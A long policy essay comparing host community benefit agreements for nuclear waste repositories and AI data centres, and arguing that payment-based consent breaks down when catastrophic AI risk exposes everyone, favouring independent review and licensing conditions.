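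A government that has misled a community still owes it compensation, and refusing to pay would add to the wrong. The US Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 recognised the claims of Navajo uranium miners and of people harmed by atomic bomb tests in Nevada without treating them as having agreed to the exposure. Payment on Orchid Island could work the same way if the islanders did not have to waive claims or promise support, and if the duty to remove the waste stayed in force whether or not they took the money. The Ok Tedi agreements failed this standard because they required villagers to give up claims for pollution that had already reached them.

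### Harms that some people will not trade

Some opponents would object to the money even if the host were rich, well informed and unanimous. Wallace Black Elk, a Lakota elder, regarded the force that binds the atomic nucleus as sacred, so he saw splitting the atom as trespassing on the realm of God. Many Native Americans see a duty to protect their land because it is sacred and because a people's identity depends on it. Raising the payment would not answer these objections, because the host would still be paid to do something wrong in the objectors' view.

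Charles Streadit, who led a residents' group in Northwood Manor, wanted better schools but said, "we shouldn't have to be poisoned to get improvements for our children." Residents already paid taxes and were entitled to decent schools. Suppose a government spends €8,000 per pupil in most towns and €6,000 in a poor one, then offers the missing €2,000 if the town takes an incinerator. The town would gain €2,000 per pupil, but that would only bring it up to what other towns receive without taking an incinerator.

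In *Compensation or Bribery?* (2013), a chapter on communities that host radioactive waste, Mike Hannis and Kate Rawles asked how such offers differ from corruption. The earlier distinction between an open trade and a secret deal with officials settles the easy cases. A published payment to the whole town, made after an independent safety review and subject to a vote, is hard to call a bribe because the people who receive the money also bear the risk and control the decision.

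The line is less clear when the money affects the safety judgement, as it may have when Eurajoki dropped its safety argument while bargaining over a loan. The money could have influenced what the public heard without anyone taking a private payment. Leroy's preference for settling safety before benefits is a sensible guard against this, though everyone involved usually knows already that the money is coming.

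An open process doesn't resolve the objection that the land is sacred. Mescalero chairman Wendell Chino argued that his people's tradition of protecting the earth made them better guardians of the waste than mainstream Americans, so the same broad value can support accepting or refusing it. Before discussing a price, a community can find out how many members consider the land sacred and how strongly they hold that view. Some Sac and Fox opponents of the waste store were willing to host a youth detention centre because it would serve the tribe's own children. They were judging each facility by its purpose, and more money would not have changed the purpose of the waste store.

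### Tests for an agreement

The critics disagree about whether payment is ever acceptable, but their objections suggest several tests for an agreement.

- **Reduce the risk before paying for it.** The National Academies chapter on siting holds that society should avoid a risk where it reasonably can, and should compensate only for what remains. A developer should therefore have to show that the facility is necessary and that it has not saved money on safety by paying the neighbours instead.
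- **Count the hazards already there.** In an interview with The Sun Magazine, Bullard complained that regulators assess each new facility alone. If four plants each add a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and the limit for any one plant is 2 in 100,000, a fifth identical plant passes even though the total is then 5 in 100,000.
- **Give every candidate the same power to refuse.** The search for a temporary waste store failed this test, since a governor could protect a county from its own volunteers but had no say over a tribe.
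- **Ask the people who live closest.** A council can approve a plant on behalf of 10,000 residents when the 300 beside the fence oppose it. Publishing their vote separately would at least make the conflict visible, and a stronger rule would require their agreement.
- **Pay for advice whatever the answer.** Money for lawyers and scientists should arrive before negotiations begin, and the community should keep it if it refuses.
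- **Keep ordinary public services out of the bargain.** A school or clinic that other towns receive without hosting anything is not a benefit of hosting.
- **Leave residents free to speak and sue.** Ignace's agreement does poorly here, because the township promised not to criticise the project and waived further compensation.

Östhammar comes closest to passing because it had a publicly funded review, a right to refuse and an agreement that favoured the losing town. But SKB looked mainly at towns that already had nuclear facilities, and the Swedish government could in principle have overridden a refusal.

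Two of the National Academies' principles can also conflict. One is that unavoidable risks should be spread widely among the people who benefit, and the other is that siting should be as voluntary as reasonably possible. To spread facilities evenly among rich and poor districts, the state will have to override some refusals, but if it honours every refusal, the facilities will tend to go where people most need the money. A veto is still the better starting point for a poor community, because a state that can override a rich town can usually override a poor one more easily. However, the veto protects the community only if it can still pay for its schools after turning down the facility.

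## Benefit agreements for AI data centres

The AI industry already signs host community benefit agreements for data centres, the buildings full of servers on which companies train and run AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten of them from across the United States. Most have other names, such as "development agreement", and the researchers could get some of them only by filing public-records requests.

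### What a town gains and what it gives up

Data centres need many more workers to build than to run. In Saline Township, Michigan, the developer Related Digital is building a campus that Oracle, a cloud computing company, will run for the AI developer OpenAI. The companies building it promise 2,500 construction jobs and 450 jobs on site, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026). The forecast in the Marysville, Ohio, agreement is much lower, at about 50 permanent jobs from an investment of around $1 billion, or $20 million per job.

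Towns often gain more from property tax than from benefit agreements, though many return much of the tax to attract the developer. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, expects up to $1 billion in property tax from its data centre project and will return an estimated $529 million. The developer will pay $18 million into a community fund, about one dollar for every $29 the city returns. The tax break could still be a good deal if the developer would otherwise have built elsewhere, but it is a bad one if the developer would have come anyway. St. Louis negotiated almost $16 million for the community without offering a tax break, though a large city may have more to attract a developer.

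Neighbours of a data centre have to live with noise from its cooling equipment and generators, and with the loss of open land. The centre can also use hundreds of thousands of gallons of water a day (Planet Detroit, 2025). Developers can choose cooling systems that use less water, but these generally use more electricity.

If a utility builds power lines for a data centre that later closes, its other customers, including those well beyond the town, could end up paying for them. The Saline campus is designed for 1,383 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Michigan's regulator approved the campus's power contracts in December 2025 on condition that the utility, DTE Electric, bear any costs it could not recover from Oracle's subsidiary (Michigan Public Service Commission, *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center*, 2025).

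### Three agreements

The table compares Saline's settlement with agreements in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and Frederick County, Maryland. The Lancaster terms come from the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025).

| | Lancaster | Saline Township | Frederick County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chirisa Technology Parks, through three landowning companies | Related Digital | Catellus |
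| Money | $20 million | $14 million | More than $110 million |
| Electricity | All "clean", but certificates count | Separate contracts with the utility | Money for a community solar project |
| Water | At most 20,000 gallons of city water a day per campus | No evaporative cooling | Drinking-water limit falls from 1.5 million to 0.3 million gallons a day once a reclaimed supply is ready |
| Noise limit | Existing background level at nearby homes and parks | 55 decibels at the boundary | 55 decibels at the boundary |
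| If the developer breaks a term | City can seek a court order | Court can enforce its judgment | County can seek damages after 60 days and non-binding arbitration |

Lancaster's agreement runs for 20 years. The developer pays half the $20 million into an economic development fund and half into a city environmental fund. Every instalment depends on the two buildings on the eastern campus. The largest building, planned for the western campus, adds nothing to the total.

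The promise of clean electricity is weaker than it sounds. The owners can meet it by buying certificates for renewable power generated anywhere in the United States, while the servers draw ordinary power from the grid. A ten-year contract signed before a building opens satisfies the promise for all 20 years. If the contract covers only 80% clean power at an eastern building, the owner pays $2.5 million and has no further duty. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* points out that the agreement also does not state how much electricity the site will use.

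Lancaster's enforcement terms are stronger. The developer must provide a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay, or another guarantee the city accepts, so the city can collect missed payments. A court could stop operations for other breaches, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. But only the parties can enforce the contract, so residents depend on the city to act. After the first noise tests, the city can demand another test only once every two years.

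The contract is a public record, except for material that state law lets the city withhold. The council considered it on 20 November 2025, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement* (2025). The community group Lancaster Stands Up said it had received the text only two days before the vote.

Saline Township, which has 2,277 residents, at first refused to rezone farmland for the campus. Its board voted 4–1 against the rezoning on 10 September 2025, and Related Digital sued two days later. The company accused the township of "exclusionary zoning", which means unreasonably shutting out a legitimate use of land. The township had no industrial areas, which made the claim harder to fight, and its lawyers warned that it might have to pay large damages.

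Three weeks after refusing the data centre, Saline Township voted 4–1 on 1 October to clear the way for a settlement. The township's attorney called the settlement "the lesser of two evils" and said that nobody should read the vote as support for the data centre (WEMU, *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center*, 2025). A neighbour later claimed that the trustees had made the deal in secret, but a judge refused to let her join the case (WEMU, *Lawsuit aimed at stopping Saline Township data center rejected*, 2026).

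Saline's money includes $8 million for fire services, $4 million for preserving farmland and $2 million for community projects, according to Planet Detroit. Sheldon reports only $2 million for farmland in *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward*, but the $4 million figure is consistent with the companies' stated total of $14 million. The developer must also pay to fix neighbours' wells if its operations dry them out, and set up a fund of $5 million to $10 million for closing the site.

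Frederick County obtained far more money, and Catellus agreed to build nearly 20% less than it had planned, according to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026). But the county had already approved the campus, and Maryland's Supreme Court had blocked a referendum that could have overturned the zoning. In return for the money, the county froze its zoning rules during construction. Any new county rule that restricts what the developer may build automatically counts as a breach.

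None of the three hosts had a secure right to refuse when it bargained. In Lancaster, the zoning officer had advised in February 2025 that existing rules allowed the data centres, and the developer had bought the land and begun demolition before the council voted. The payments are therefore poor evidence of how much compensation residents would want if they were free to refuse a data centre. They are closer to what a developer will pay to avoid disputes with its neighbours and gain protection from new rules.

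### Checking the promises

Some agreements make it hard for residents to see what the developer is doing. In DeKalb, Illinois, the agreement keeps building plans confidential and requires the city to give the developer time to review and redact documents before releasing them under a public-records request.

In Saline, the dispute over secrecy concerns electricity. The regulator refused to let Michigan's attorney general examine the heavily redacted power contracts, according to her office's *Attorney General's Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026). The regulator's chair had said that the contracts bring "a net financial benefit to DTE's other customers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle, OpenAI Approved to Power Michigan Data Center* (2025). He may be right, but the public cannot check his claim while the contracts are redacted. The attorney general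 challenged the approval in the state's Court of Appeals in April 2026.

Companies also make pledges outside these agreements. In June 2026, Oracle and its partners, including OpenAI, announced a $10 million grant to expand a recreation centre in Saline (Oracle, 2026). The grant is five times the township's community fund, but a press release alone gives residents little to enforce if the money comes late.

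It is too early to tell whether developers will keep most of their promises. Water utilities and environmental advocates told the Federation of American Scientists that they lacked standard reports for comparing a site's actual use with what its developer had promised. Several interviewees knew of no data centre that had closed, so the clauses on clearing a disused site are largely untested.

In Warrenton, Missouri, a data centre developer must create 70 jobs across two phases or make extra payments. This appears to contradict the Federation's own conclusion that none of the ten agreements had binding employment requirements.

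### Nothing about the models

The Lancaster agreement covers noise, water, discarded hardware and the colour of the outdoor lighting, but it contains no term about the AI models that companies will train or run on the site. If an emergency at the site cost the city more than $25,000, the owners would pay the excess. But if criminals used a model running there to shut down a hospital's computers in another state, the agreement would give the hospital no claim. It also does not provide for a training accident or for a model that its operators could no longer control.

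Published summaries of the Saline settlement list no such term either, and the Federation's comparison of ten agreements has no category for one. The contracts could still contain such a clause, but researchers who recorded lighting standards would probably have mentioned it.

The gap exists partly because Lancaster signed with the companies that own the land. CoreWeave, the first tenant, provides computing power to other companies. Neither CoreWeave nor the AI developers that might use its servers are parties to the agreement. A city council is also unlikely to have anyone who can judge whether a model is safe.

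Lancaster could have asked for a clause requiring the owners to report serious AI incidents and make their tenants do the same. It could then have gone to court if they failed to report an incident, just as it can over noise. Even a court order to stop operations would have a limited effect, though, because copies of the same model might be running in other data centres.

The hosts' benefits fit the local burdens reasonably well. The money Saline receives pays for fire protection and farmland, both of which the campus affects. But if a model trained there caused a worldwide catastrophe, the township's 2,277 residents would make up about one in every 3.6 million people exposed, and everyone else would have had no part in the contract.

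### Whether a refusal could slow AI

Towns might still protect outsiders indirectly. If enough of them refused data centres, or accepted them only with safety conditions, AI developers would have to meet the conditions or make do with less computing power.

Local opposition is growing. The Federation tracked 42 local measures on data centres, of which 14 were temporary bans and 33 dated from 2026. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centres from the city permanently. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, the council unanimously approved an agreement for an $8 billion campus in August 2025. The following year, 66% of voters there backed a rule requiring voter approval for any tax incentive to a data centre developer.

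A developer that fails in one town can try another. Clayco withdrew its plan for a 440-acre data centre in St. Charles, Missouri, in August 2025. Leader Publications reports that the council in Festus, Missouri, later voted 6 to 2 to approve an agreement with the same company. Festus is due to receive $40 million over ten years, but it will forgo at least 95% of the tax on the project's equipment and other personal property for 15 years.

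AI data centres differ from nuclear waste repositories mainly in number. Posiva needed only one repository, which gave Eurajoki leverage. Oracle alone had 147 data centres in operation and 64 more on the way in December 2025, according to *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* (Pitcock, 2025).

Suppose a developer has ten suitable sites and each town independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the developer will very probably find a host. If each town had a 93% chance of refusing, the developer would still have about a 50% chance of finding one. If opposition spread from one town to the next, refusals would tend to come together and the developer's odds would be worse.

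States can do more than towns because they can act on many sites at once. In July 2026 New York's governor imposed the country's first statewide pause on data centre permits. Developers can still build in another state, and some states compete for them. Kansas, for example, offers large data centres a 20-year sales tax exemption. States can also weaken a town's position. Texas limits how local governments may use community benefit agreements. Saline had to defend its refusal in a state court.

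Electricity may give a state more leverage than land does, since few places can quickly provide enough power for a site the size of Saline's. Michigan's regulator used its authority over the electricity contracts to protect customers. Pennsylvania's governor has made some tax incentives conditional on developers providing information about energy costs, transparency, jobs and environmental protection. A state could add model safety to such a list, and the condition would apply to every developer that wanted the incentive, though developers that could do without the money could ignore it.

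So far, communities have mainly objected to noise, water use and rising electricity bills. A developer can address all three without making its AI models any safer. Communities that refuse data centres on these grounds may delay some AI projects, but they would delay careful and careless developers alike, and a developer may then find a site in a community that asks for less.

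## What fails when the exposed group is everyone

A data centre agreement can pay for noise and water use because those burdens are mostly local. A nuclear waste agreement also limits payment to a defined group, but some of the people exposed fall outside it because they live in the next municipality, live across a national border, or have not been born yet. Each of these groups creates a different problem for the agreement. Catastrophic AI risk exposes everyone.

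### Neighbours without the tax

Eurajoki's council could veto the Finnish repository, and the municipality collects the property tax on it, but the surrounding municipalities have neither a veto nor any of the tax. Kari, Kojo and Litmanen (2010), in *Community Divided*, surveyed people on both sides of Eurajoki's boundary in June 2008, asking whether the waste of Finland's two nuclear power companies should go to Olkiluoto, the site in Eurajoki. The table also includes answers to a similar question from a 2007 national survey.

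| Respondents | In favour | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurajoki, 2008 | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| Neighbouring municipalities, 2008 | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Finland as a whole, 2007 | 42% | 37% | 21% |

Support was 11 percentage points lower among the neighbours than in Eurajoki, although both groups expected similar effects from the repository. In Eurajoki, 66% thought it was good for local employment, compared with 62% of the neighbours. The shares who saw an explicit or high threat to general health were also close, at 46% and 44%.

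Tax may explain the gap in support. Someone from a neighbouring town can take a job at Olkiluoto, but the property tax stays in Eurajoki. Among the benefits respondents rated most highly, local services showed the widest gap, with 45% of respondents in Eurajoki and 37% in neighbouring towns seeing a positive effect. Municipal tax helps pay for those services. But Eurajoki's residents also felt better informed, which could have raised support on its own. Only 606 of the 3,000 people sampled replied, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

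Eurajoki was divided too. More than a third of respondents there opposed disposal at Olkiluoto, but the council approved one expansion of the repository without a vote in December 2008 and another by 22 votes to 4 in August 2009.

In 2017 the neighbouring municipality of Luvia merged with Eurajoki. Luvia's residents joined the host community without moving closer to the waste, which shows that a municipal boundary is an arbitrary measure of risk.

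Developers can deal with this by paying the neighbours as well. *Abgeltungen in der Entsorgung radioaktiver Abfälle* (Jordi 2022) reports that the Swiss waste store at Würenlingen pays about CHF 2 million a year to its host and four neighbouring municipalities, an average of CHF 400,000 each. Split among 40 municipalities, the same sum would average CHF 50,000 each, so paying a larger group requires either more money or smaller payments.

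### A repository two kilometres from Germany

A national border is harder to deal with than a municipal one because it also determines who can vote. Switzerland plans to build its repository at Stadel, just over two kilometres from the German municipality of Hohentengen. German citizens in Hohentengen will not be able to vote in the Swiss national vote expected in about 2033, although Swiss citizens in Geneva, more than 200 kilometres away, will.

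German officials asked for payment twice in September 2026. According to watson, Martin Kistler, head of the Waldshut district, told a public meeting near the site on 7 September that the project was an imposition on his region and that the border should make no difference. Ten days later Rita Schwarzelühr-Sutter, a state secretary in Germany's environment ministry, said that people on both sides of the border had to carry the burden and deserved appropriate compensation. According to dpa-AFX, she added that the Swiss government had promised it.

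She was responding to a Swiss environmental report that ruled out significant effects on neighbouring countries. According to the report, construction traffic near the border would increase slightly. Once the repository opens, lorries would bring about three loads of low- and intermediate-level waste a day, and later one load of high-level waste a week.

This finding weakens any German claim for compensation, which under the Swiss rules depends on proof of harm. The main payment rewards help with a Swiss national task, but that is a weak reason to exclude Germans. People who help another country dispose of its waste have at least as good a claim to a reward as citizens who used the electricity.

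According to Swissnuclear's *Settlements and compensation*, the nuclear companies' payments are voluntary on both sides of the Swiss-German border, and the negotiating phase began at the end of 2025. The companies intend to pay municipalities within an "impact perimeter", the area with a functional connection to the repository. The state of Baden-Württemberg and the district of Waldshut have joined the early talks.

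A fund linked to the Swiss nuclear power plant at Leibstadt has already supported cultural, social and sports projects across the border in three German municipalities, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2023, *Zu den Verhandlungen über „Abgeltungen“ und „Kompensationen“*). The companies can choose to pay foreigners, but the foreigners can't insist on payment or vote against the repository.

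*Sachplan geologische Tiefenlager* (Schorneck, Röthlisberger and Rohr, 2025) found clearly more critical attitudes in the German municipalities near the Swiss sites than in the Swiss municipalities. Most German respondents also thought the plans had affected the mood in the region, while most respondents overall saw no effect. The German residents' lack of a vote could explain the difference, but the survey did not test this. Only 488 of the 3,358 respondents lived in Germany, fewer than the survey's target.

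Money can also change who claims to be affected. In *Über Geld spricht man nicht*, Grau (2022) told a conference that people feel more affected when money is available. He may be right, but some municipalities may simply not have spoken up until somebody asked them.

Independent review is easier to extend across a border than money or votes. BASE's *Switzerland proposes nuclear repository near German border* (2022) reports that after the Swiss waste agency named the site in 2022, Germany's own expert group set out to assess whether the choice was plausible. Germany did not need a share of the payments to do this.

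### People who cannot sign

*Focus Tiefenlager* (Bundesamt für Energie, August 2026), a newsletter from the Swiss energy office, counts people not yet born among those affected by the repository. A girl born in Hohentengen in 2026 would be 24 when the first waste arrived in 2050 and 99 when the repository closed. Almost everyone who ever lives near the sealed repository will be born after her, so they cannot sign an agreement now.

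In the 2008 survey around Eurajoki, 56% of respondents saw an explicit or high threat to the health of future generations, while 42% saw one to their own or their family's health. The agreement gave money and a veto to current residents, the group that fewer respondents thought was threatened.

Waste funds solve part of the problem by making electricity users pay for disposal instead of leaving the bill to later taxpayers. Sweden's Nuclear Waste Fund holds about SEK 83 billion, raised through a fee on each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, according to *What Fälldin Knew*, an essay by Sara Eson, a former employee of the Swedish developer SKB. But paying for a repository is different from compensating someone whose well it contaminates 500 years later.

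No fund can be relied on to last as long as spent fuel stays dangerous, which is much longer than 1,000 years. At 2% a year above inflation, €10 million would grow to about €72 million in 100 years, which would be useful to a town. After 1,000 years it would be about €4 quadrillion, more than 30 times what the whole world now produces in a year, and no real fund could grow like that.

Retrievable waste gives later generations something closer to a right to refuse. Swiss law requires that the waste remain recoverable without great effort until the repository closes, so residents who discovered a leak in 2090 could still ask for the waste to be removed.

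Keeping waste within reach has its own risks. SRzG (2026), a German foundation that campaigns for the rights of future generations, warns that waste in surface stores is more exposed to plane crashes and attacks than waste deep underground. Germany's process may not finish before 2066 and, on pessimistic assumptions, could last until 2094. SRzG argues that each year of delay endangers people alive today, especially the young. A generation that leaves waste accessible for its descendants may therefore bear more of the risk itself.

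Later generations cannot consent at all, but money and engineering still do them some good. For example, a well-built repository protects them even though they never agreed to it.

### No other site and nowhere to move

Catastrophic AI risk extends to neighbours, foreigners and later generations alike. Several parts of a host agreement depend on people outside the exposed group, but this risk leaves no one outside it.

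Choosing a site is one of the parts of the model that fail when everyone is exposed. If Posiva had built in Loviisa instead of Eurajoki, most of the local risk would have moved there too. If an AI developer moves a data centre from Michigan to Norway, the noise, water use and tax revenue move with it, but a model trained in Norway could still cause a catastrophe in Michigan. An auction between the two places could find the one whose residents object least to the building, but it could not find a place less exposed to the model.

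Residents of a host town can also move away, although many poor families cannot afford to. A family that fears the repository at Olkiluoto could sell its house and leave, but moving would not protect a family from human extinction.

Some AI disasters would not harm everyone. If criminals used a model to shut down one country's power grid, people elsewhere might be safe and able to help. More of the host agreement could work in such cases, because there would still be a public outside the exposed group. The difficulties below apply most fully to global harm.

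### A veto held by everyone

A town uses its veto through a council or a referendum. If each of the world's 8.2 billion people held a personal veto, a single refusal would stop AI development. Even if each person independently had only a one in a billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,200,000,000, or about 0.03%.

Giving each person a veto would in practice ban AI projects, because some people would refuse on principle and others would hold out for money. If a project were worth $1 trillion and everyone else had agreed, the last person could demand almost all of that sum.

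Under a majority vote, one person can no longer block the project, but 51% of people can commit the other 49%, about 4 billion people, to it. Host towns also overrule minorities. Eurajoki's council approved the repository against the votes of seven members. But opponents there could move away, and a national safety regulator could still refuse a licence. An outvoted 4 billion would have nowhere to move, and there is no worldwide regulator yet.

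Giving the veto to governments would reduce the number of parties that must agree, but if each of 193 countries had an independent 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree is about 0.005%. With ten large blocs, the chance would be about 60%, but each bloc would speak for hundreds of millions of people, many of whom might disagree with it. Governments that wanted the technology for their own armies also might not represent their citizens' fears well.

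The subject of the vote is also hard to define. Eurajoki approved a repository at a known place, for spent fuel produced in Finland. AI developers release new models every few months, so a vote on one model would soon be out of date, and a vote on AI in general would come close to approving whatever developers build later.

### Who is left to pay

Finland has about 5.6 million people and Eurajoki, the host community, has about 9,300, so there are roughly 600 Finns for each resident. If every Finn paid €1, each resident could receive about €600. The payers would hardly notice the cost, but the sum would be large enough to matter to the residents.

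Compensating a host community works because the exposed group is small. If a share *f* of the population is exposed and everyone else pays €1, each exposed person receives (1 − *f*)/*f* euros.

| Share of the population exposed | Payers for each exposed person | Each exposed person receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 600 | 599 | €599 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | €9 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | €1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.11 | €0.11 |
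| Everyone | 0 | Nothing |

When everyone is exposed, no outside public is left to pay compensation. Money could still move from the people who profit most from AI to everyone else, but each person would receive little. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. Divided among 8.2 billion people, that is about $8.50 each a year.

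Dividing all of OpenAI's reported revenue among everyone in the world would give each person about $8.60 and leave the company nothing for computers, electricity or staff. Five AI developers of the same size could together pay about $43 a person if they also gave up all their revenue. By comparison, the repository's property tax was expected to peak at about €300 a year for each of the 6,000 people who lived in Eurajoki before the merger. Paying everyone in the world $300 a year would cost about $2.5 trillion, roughly 35 times OpenAI's reported revenue.

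The payment also looks small beside the risk. Suppose a year of AI development carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Paying $8.54 to each person for that risk would value each life at $8,540. Rich countries commonly value a life at millions of dollars when deciding how much to spend on road safety.

If AI leads to better medicines or higher wages, many people could gain far more than $9 without receiving a compensation payment. This is the best reply to the arithmetic, and it may be right. But it changes the question from how to compensate a host to whether the technology's benefits justify its risks to the same people. A public can debate that question and vote on it, but sending everyone $8.54 would not help answer it.

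### Payment has to come first

An operator can compensate the survivors and the families of the dead after an ordinary accident. Human extinction would leave no one to claim, award or spend compensation, so any payment for this risk would have to come before the harm.

A smaller catastrophe would leave survivors, but compensation could still far exceed what any company could pay. If AI killed 1% of the world's population, or 82 million people, compensation of $1 million per death would total $82 trillion, more than 1,000 times OpenAI's reported annual revenue. Insurance could increase the money available, but the people killed still couldn't claim it.

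Liability gives an AI developer too little reason to be careful about the worst outcomes. A company with $100 billion in assets can lose at most $100 billion, whether it causes $200 billion of damage or $82 trillion.

Paying in advance solves only the timing problem. Once an AI developer has paid a fixed sum, the payment gives it no financial reason to be careful. To affect the developer's conduct, the payment would have to depend on something observable before a catastrophe. For example, the developer might lose a deposit if inspectors found that it had skipped a safety test. Such a deposit resembles a penalty clause in a good neighbor agreement more than compensation for harm.

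### An agreement with one AI developer

Eurajoki negotiated with Posiva and its owners because nobody else was going to build a spent fuel repository in Finland. A refusal or a safety condition therefore applied to the whole hazard. But several AI developers are working on advanced models at the same time, and any of them might cause a catastrophe.

Suppose five AI developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. An agreement that eliminated one developer's risk would lower the total to about 3.9%. Four of the five would have to sign such agreements to bring it down to 1%.

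If one AI developer agreed to slow down, its rivals might hurry to win its customers. If that raised each of the other four developers' risk from 1% to 1.3%, the total risk would be about 5.1%, slightly higher than with no agreement. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show why a private contract with the most willing company, which is also likely to be one of the more careful ones, could fail to make anyone safer.

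A law can bind every AI developer in a country, including those unwilling to negotiate. Similar rules would have to cover developers in other countries, and somebody would have to check that they complied. Host agreements offer little guidance on this, because a repository is hard to hide and its owner cannot quickly rebuild it abroad.

### What could carry over

Some parts of the host agreement work better than payments when everyone is exposed, because people do not have to divide them. If the exposed group doubles, each person's share of a fixed payment halves, but a safety review or a better shutdown procedure protects the larger group just as well.

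Funded independent review is the clearest case. One thousandth of OpenAI's reported revenue would be $70 million a year. That is less than a cent per person if shared out as cash, but it would pay for 200 reviewers at $350,000 a year each. Östhammar used public money to question SKB's research, and its questions led the company to do more research. Reviewers of AI models would need the same independence from the developer, and access to the models before release. They would also need to publish enough for outsiders to judge their work, which is difficult when some details could help criminals.

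Early payment could work for AI if the public spent the money collectively. An AI developer could pay into a public fund before it trained or released a model, much as British communities receive money while repository talks are still under way. The fund could pay to protect hospitals and power grids against AI-assisted attacks. This would be mitigation, because the money would reduce harm rather than buy consent. It would do little against a catastrophe that these defences could not stop.

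A right to halt could also survive if one body held it on everyone's behalf. Workers at the Harvard Industries factory could shut down dangerous operations without a vote of the whole town. A public inspectorate could have similar power over the training or release of an AI model. It would sometimes stop a safe model by mistake, so AI developers would want a quick appeal. The inspectorate would also have to act before a developer published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. After that, nobody could be sure of recovering every copy, which would make the model harder to retrieve than waste in an open repository.

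One way to copy Sweden's payment to the losing town would be to share AI revenue with countries that have no major AI developers or data centres. This would be fairer to people who bear the risk and get little of the profit, but each person could receive only a limited amount, as the arithmetic above shows.

Another way would be to share the gains among the AI developers, so that coming second costs them less. Suppose two developers are competing for a $10 billion prize, and one can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by cutting safety tests. If the winner takes everything, cutting the tests is worth $1 billion on average. If the winner gets $6 billion and the loser $4 billion, it is worth only $200 million. Sharing the gains would allow both developers to be more careful, just as the split in Sweden allowed both towns to be more demanding.

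Such a deal would mostly pay companies, though, and the exposed public would benefit only if the companies slowed down. Competition authorities might object to rivals sharing their profits. The companies would also have to agree on the split while each still thought it might win.

### Sweden's 1977 law: a condition instead of a price

Sweden handled nuclear waste differently before it had any host towns to bargain with. The Stipulation Act of 1977 barred companies from fueling a new reactor until they had demonstrated an absolutely safe way to dispose of the waste. Permission to start a reactor therefore depended on solving the disposal problem rather than on paying the public to accept reactors whose waste had nowhere to go.

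Eson applies this precedent to AI. She recounts that Torbjörn Fälldin, the prime minister behind the law, wanted to stop the growth of nuclear power, and that many in the industry saw the law as an attack. The companies responded by developing a disposal method and building storage for spent fuel. She now thinks the demand gave the industry its legitimacy, and she wants governments to make the same demand of AI companies: "show us how you handle the consequences before you are allowed to scale."

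A condition avoids several of the problems with a host agreement. It applies before the risk begins, and it covers every developer in the country, including those that would never volunteer for an agreement. A legislature can impose it without getting the consent of 8.2 billion people or finding an outside public to pay. For catastrophic AI risk, a government might forbid developers to train models above a certain capability level until they show how they would keep those models under control.

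Eson is concerned with other harms, such as hiring software that quietly rejects applicants, ranking systems that amplify divisive politics, and automation that leaves a town without work. She also wants the price of AI to include the cost of these harms, much as the price of nuclear electricity in Sweden includes a waste fee. A fee suits gradual damage that leaves people able to repair it. For extinction, the condition is the more useful half of her proposal, because no fee could pay for repairs afterwards.

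She concedes that nuclear waste is easier to measure than the harm from an algorithm, but replies that carbon pricing also deals with diffuse harm through an imperfect measure. This is a fair answer for a fee, which can do some good even if it is only roughly right, but it is less convincing for a safety condition. A regulator can inspect a canister and test how fast copper corrodes, but has no equally settled way to show that a highly capable model will remain under control. The regulator might therefore have to choose between refusing every application and accepting weak evidence.

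Sweden's experience shows how far a condition can loosen in practice. The companies met it with a method that existed only on paper, and Sweden started six more reactors between 1980 and 1985. SKB will not bury the first canisters until about 60 years after the law passed. Eson's account of the law's success comes from inside the industry and includes a story a senior colleague told her over dinner.

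The delay has been tolerable because spent fuel can stay in pools of water while engineers finish the repository. An AI developer that starts with only a plan for controlling its model might need the finished method the day it turns the model on.

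## Schemes that would pay or insure everyone exposed

Sweden's 1977 law made disposal of nuclear waste a condition of starting a reactor but paid the public nothing. Other designs do pay, and extend the payment from the host community to everyone exposed to the risk. Alaska already has two schemes that spread income from minerals and oil well beyond the places that produce it. For AI there are only proposals, under which developers would pay people in advance for the risk, insure against the damage or share their profits.

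### Alaska: sharing what comes out of the ground

NANA earns the royalty from the Red Dog mine under its contract with Teck, but it must share most of the money with other regional corporations. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 set up 12 of these corporations, with Alaska Native shareholders, but only some received land rich in minerals, oil or timber. Section 7(i) of the Act therefore requires each corporation to divide 70% of its net income from those resources among all twelve (Alaska Business, *The Rich Past and Uncertain Future of 7(i) and 7(j)*, 2023).

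Each corporation's share depends on how many people enrolled in it. Each corporation then passes half of what it receives to village corporations and to shareholders who belong to no village, according to the regional corporation CIRI's guide to its payments, *2026 Shareholder and Elder Distributions*. NANA's royalty in 2025 was $372 million. Ignoring the costs it may deduct, NANA would keep $112 million and put $260 million into the pool. A region with 10% of the enrolled population would receive $26 million and pass on $13 million.

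Mining News (2022) reports that NANA received about $2.4 billion from Red Dog up to 2020 and paid roughly $1.5 billion of it to the other corporations. The yearly pool has exceeded $230 million in some recent years but has often been $50 million or less. Sealaska (2026), another of the twelve corporations, announced a distribution in April 2026 that included $23.1 million from the pool. CIRI warned its shareholders that payments may stay below past levels unless new projects open. The pool will also lose Red Dog's money once the current mine closes, because Teck's next sites are on state land, which contributes nothing to the pool.

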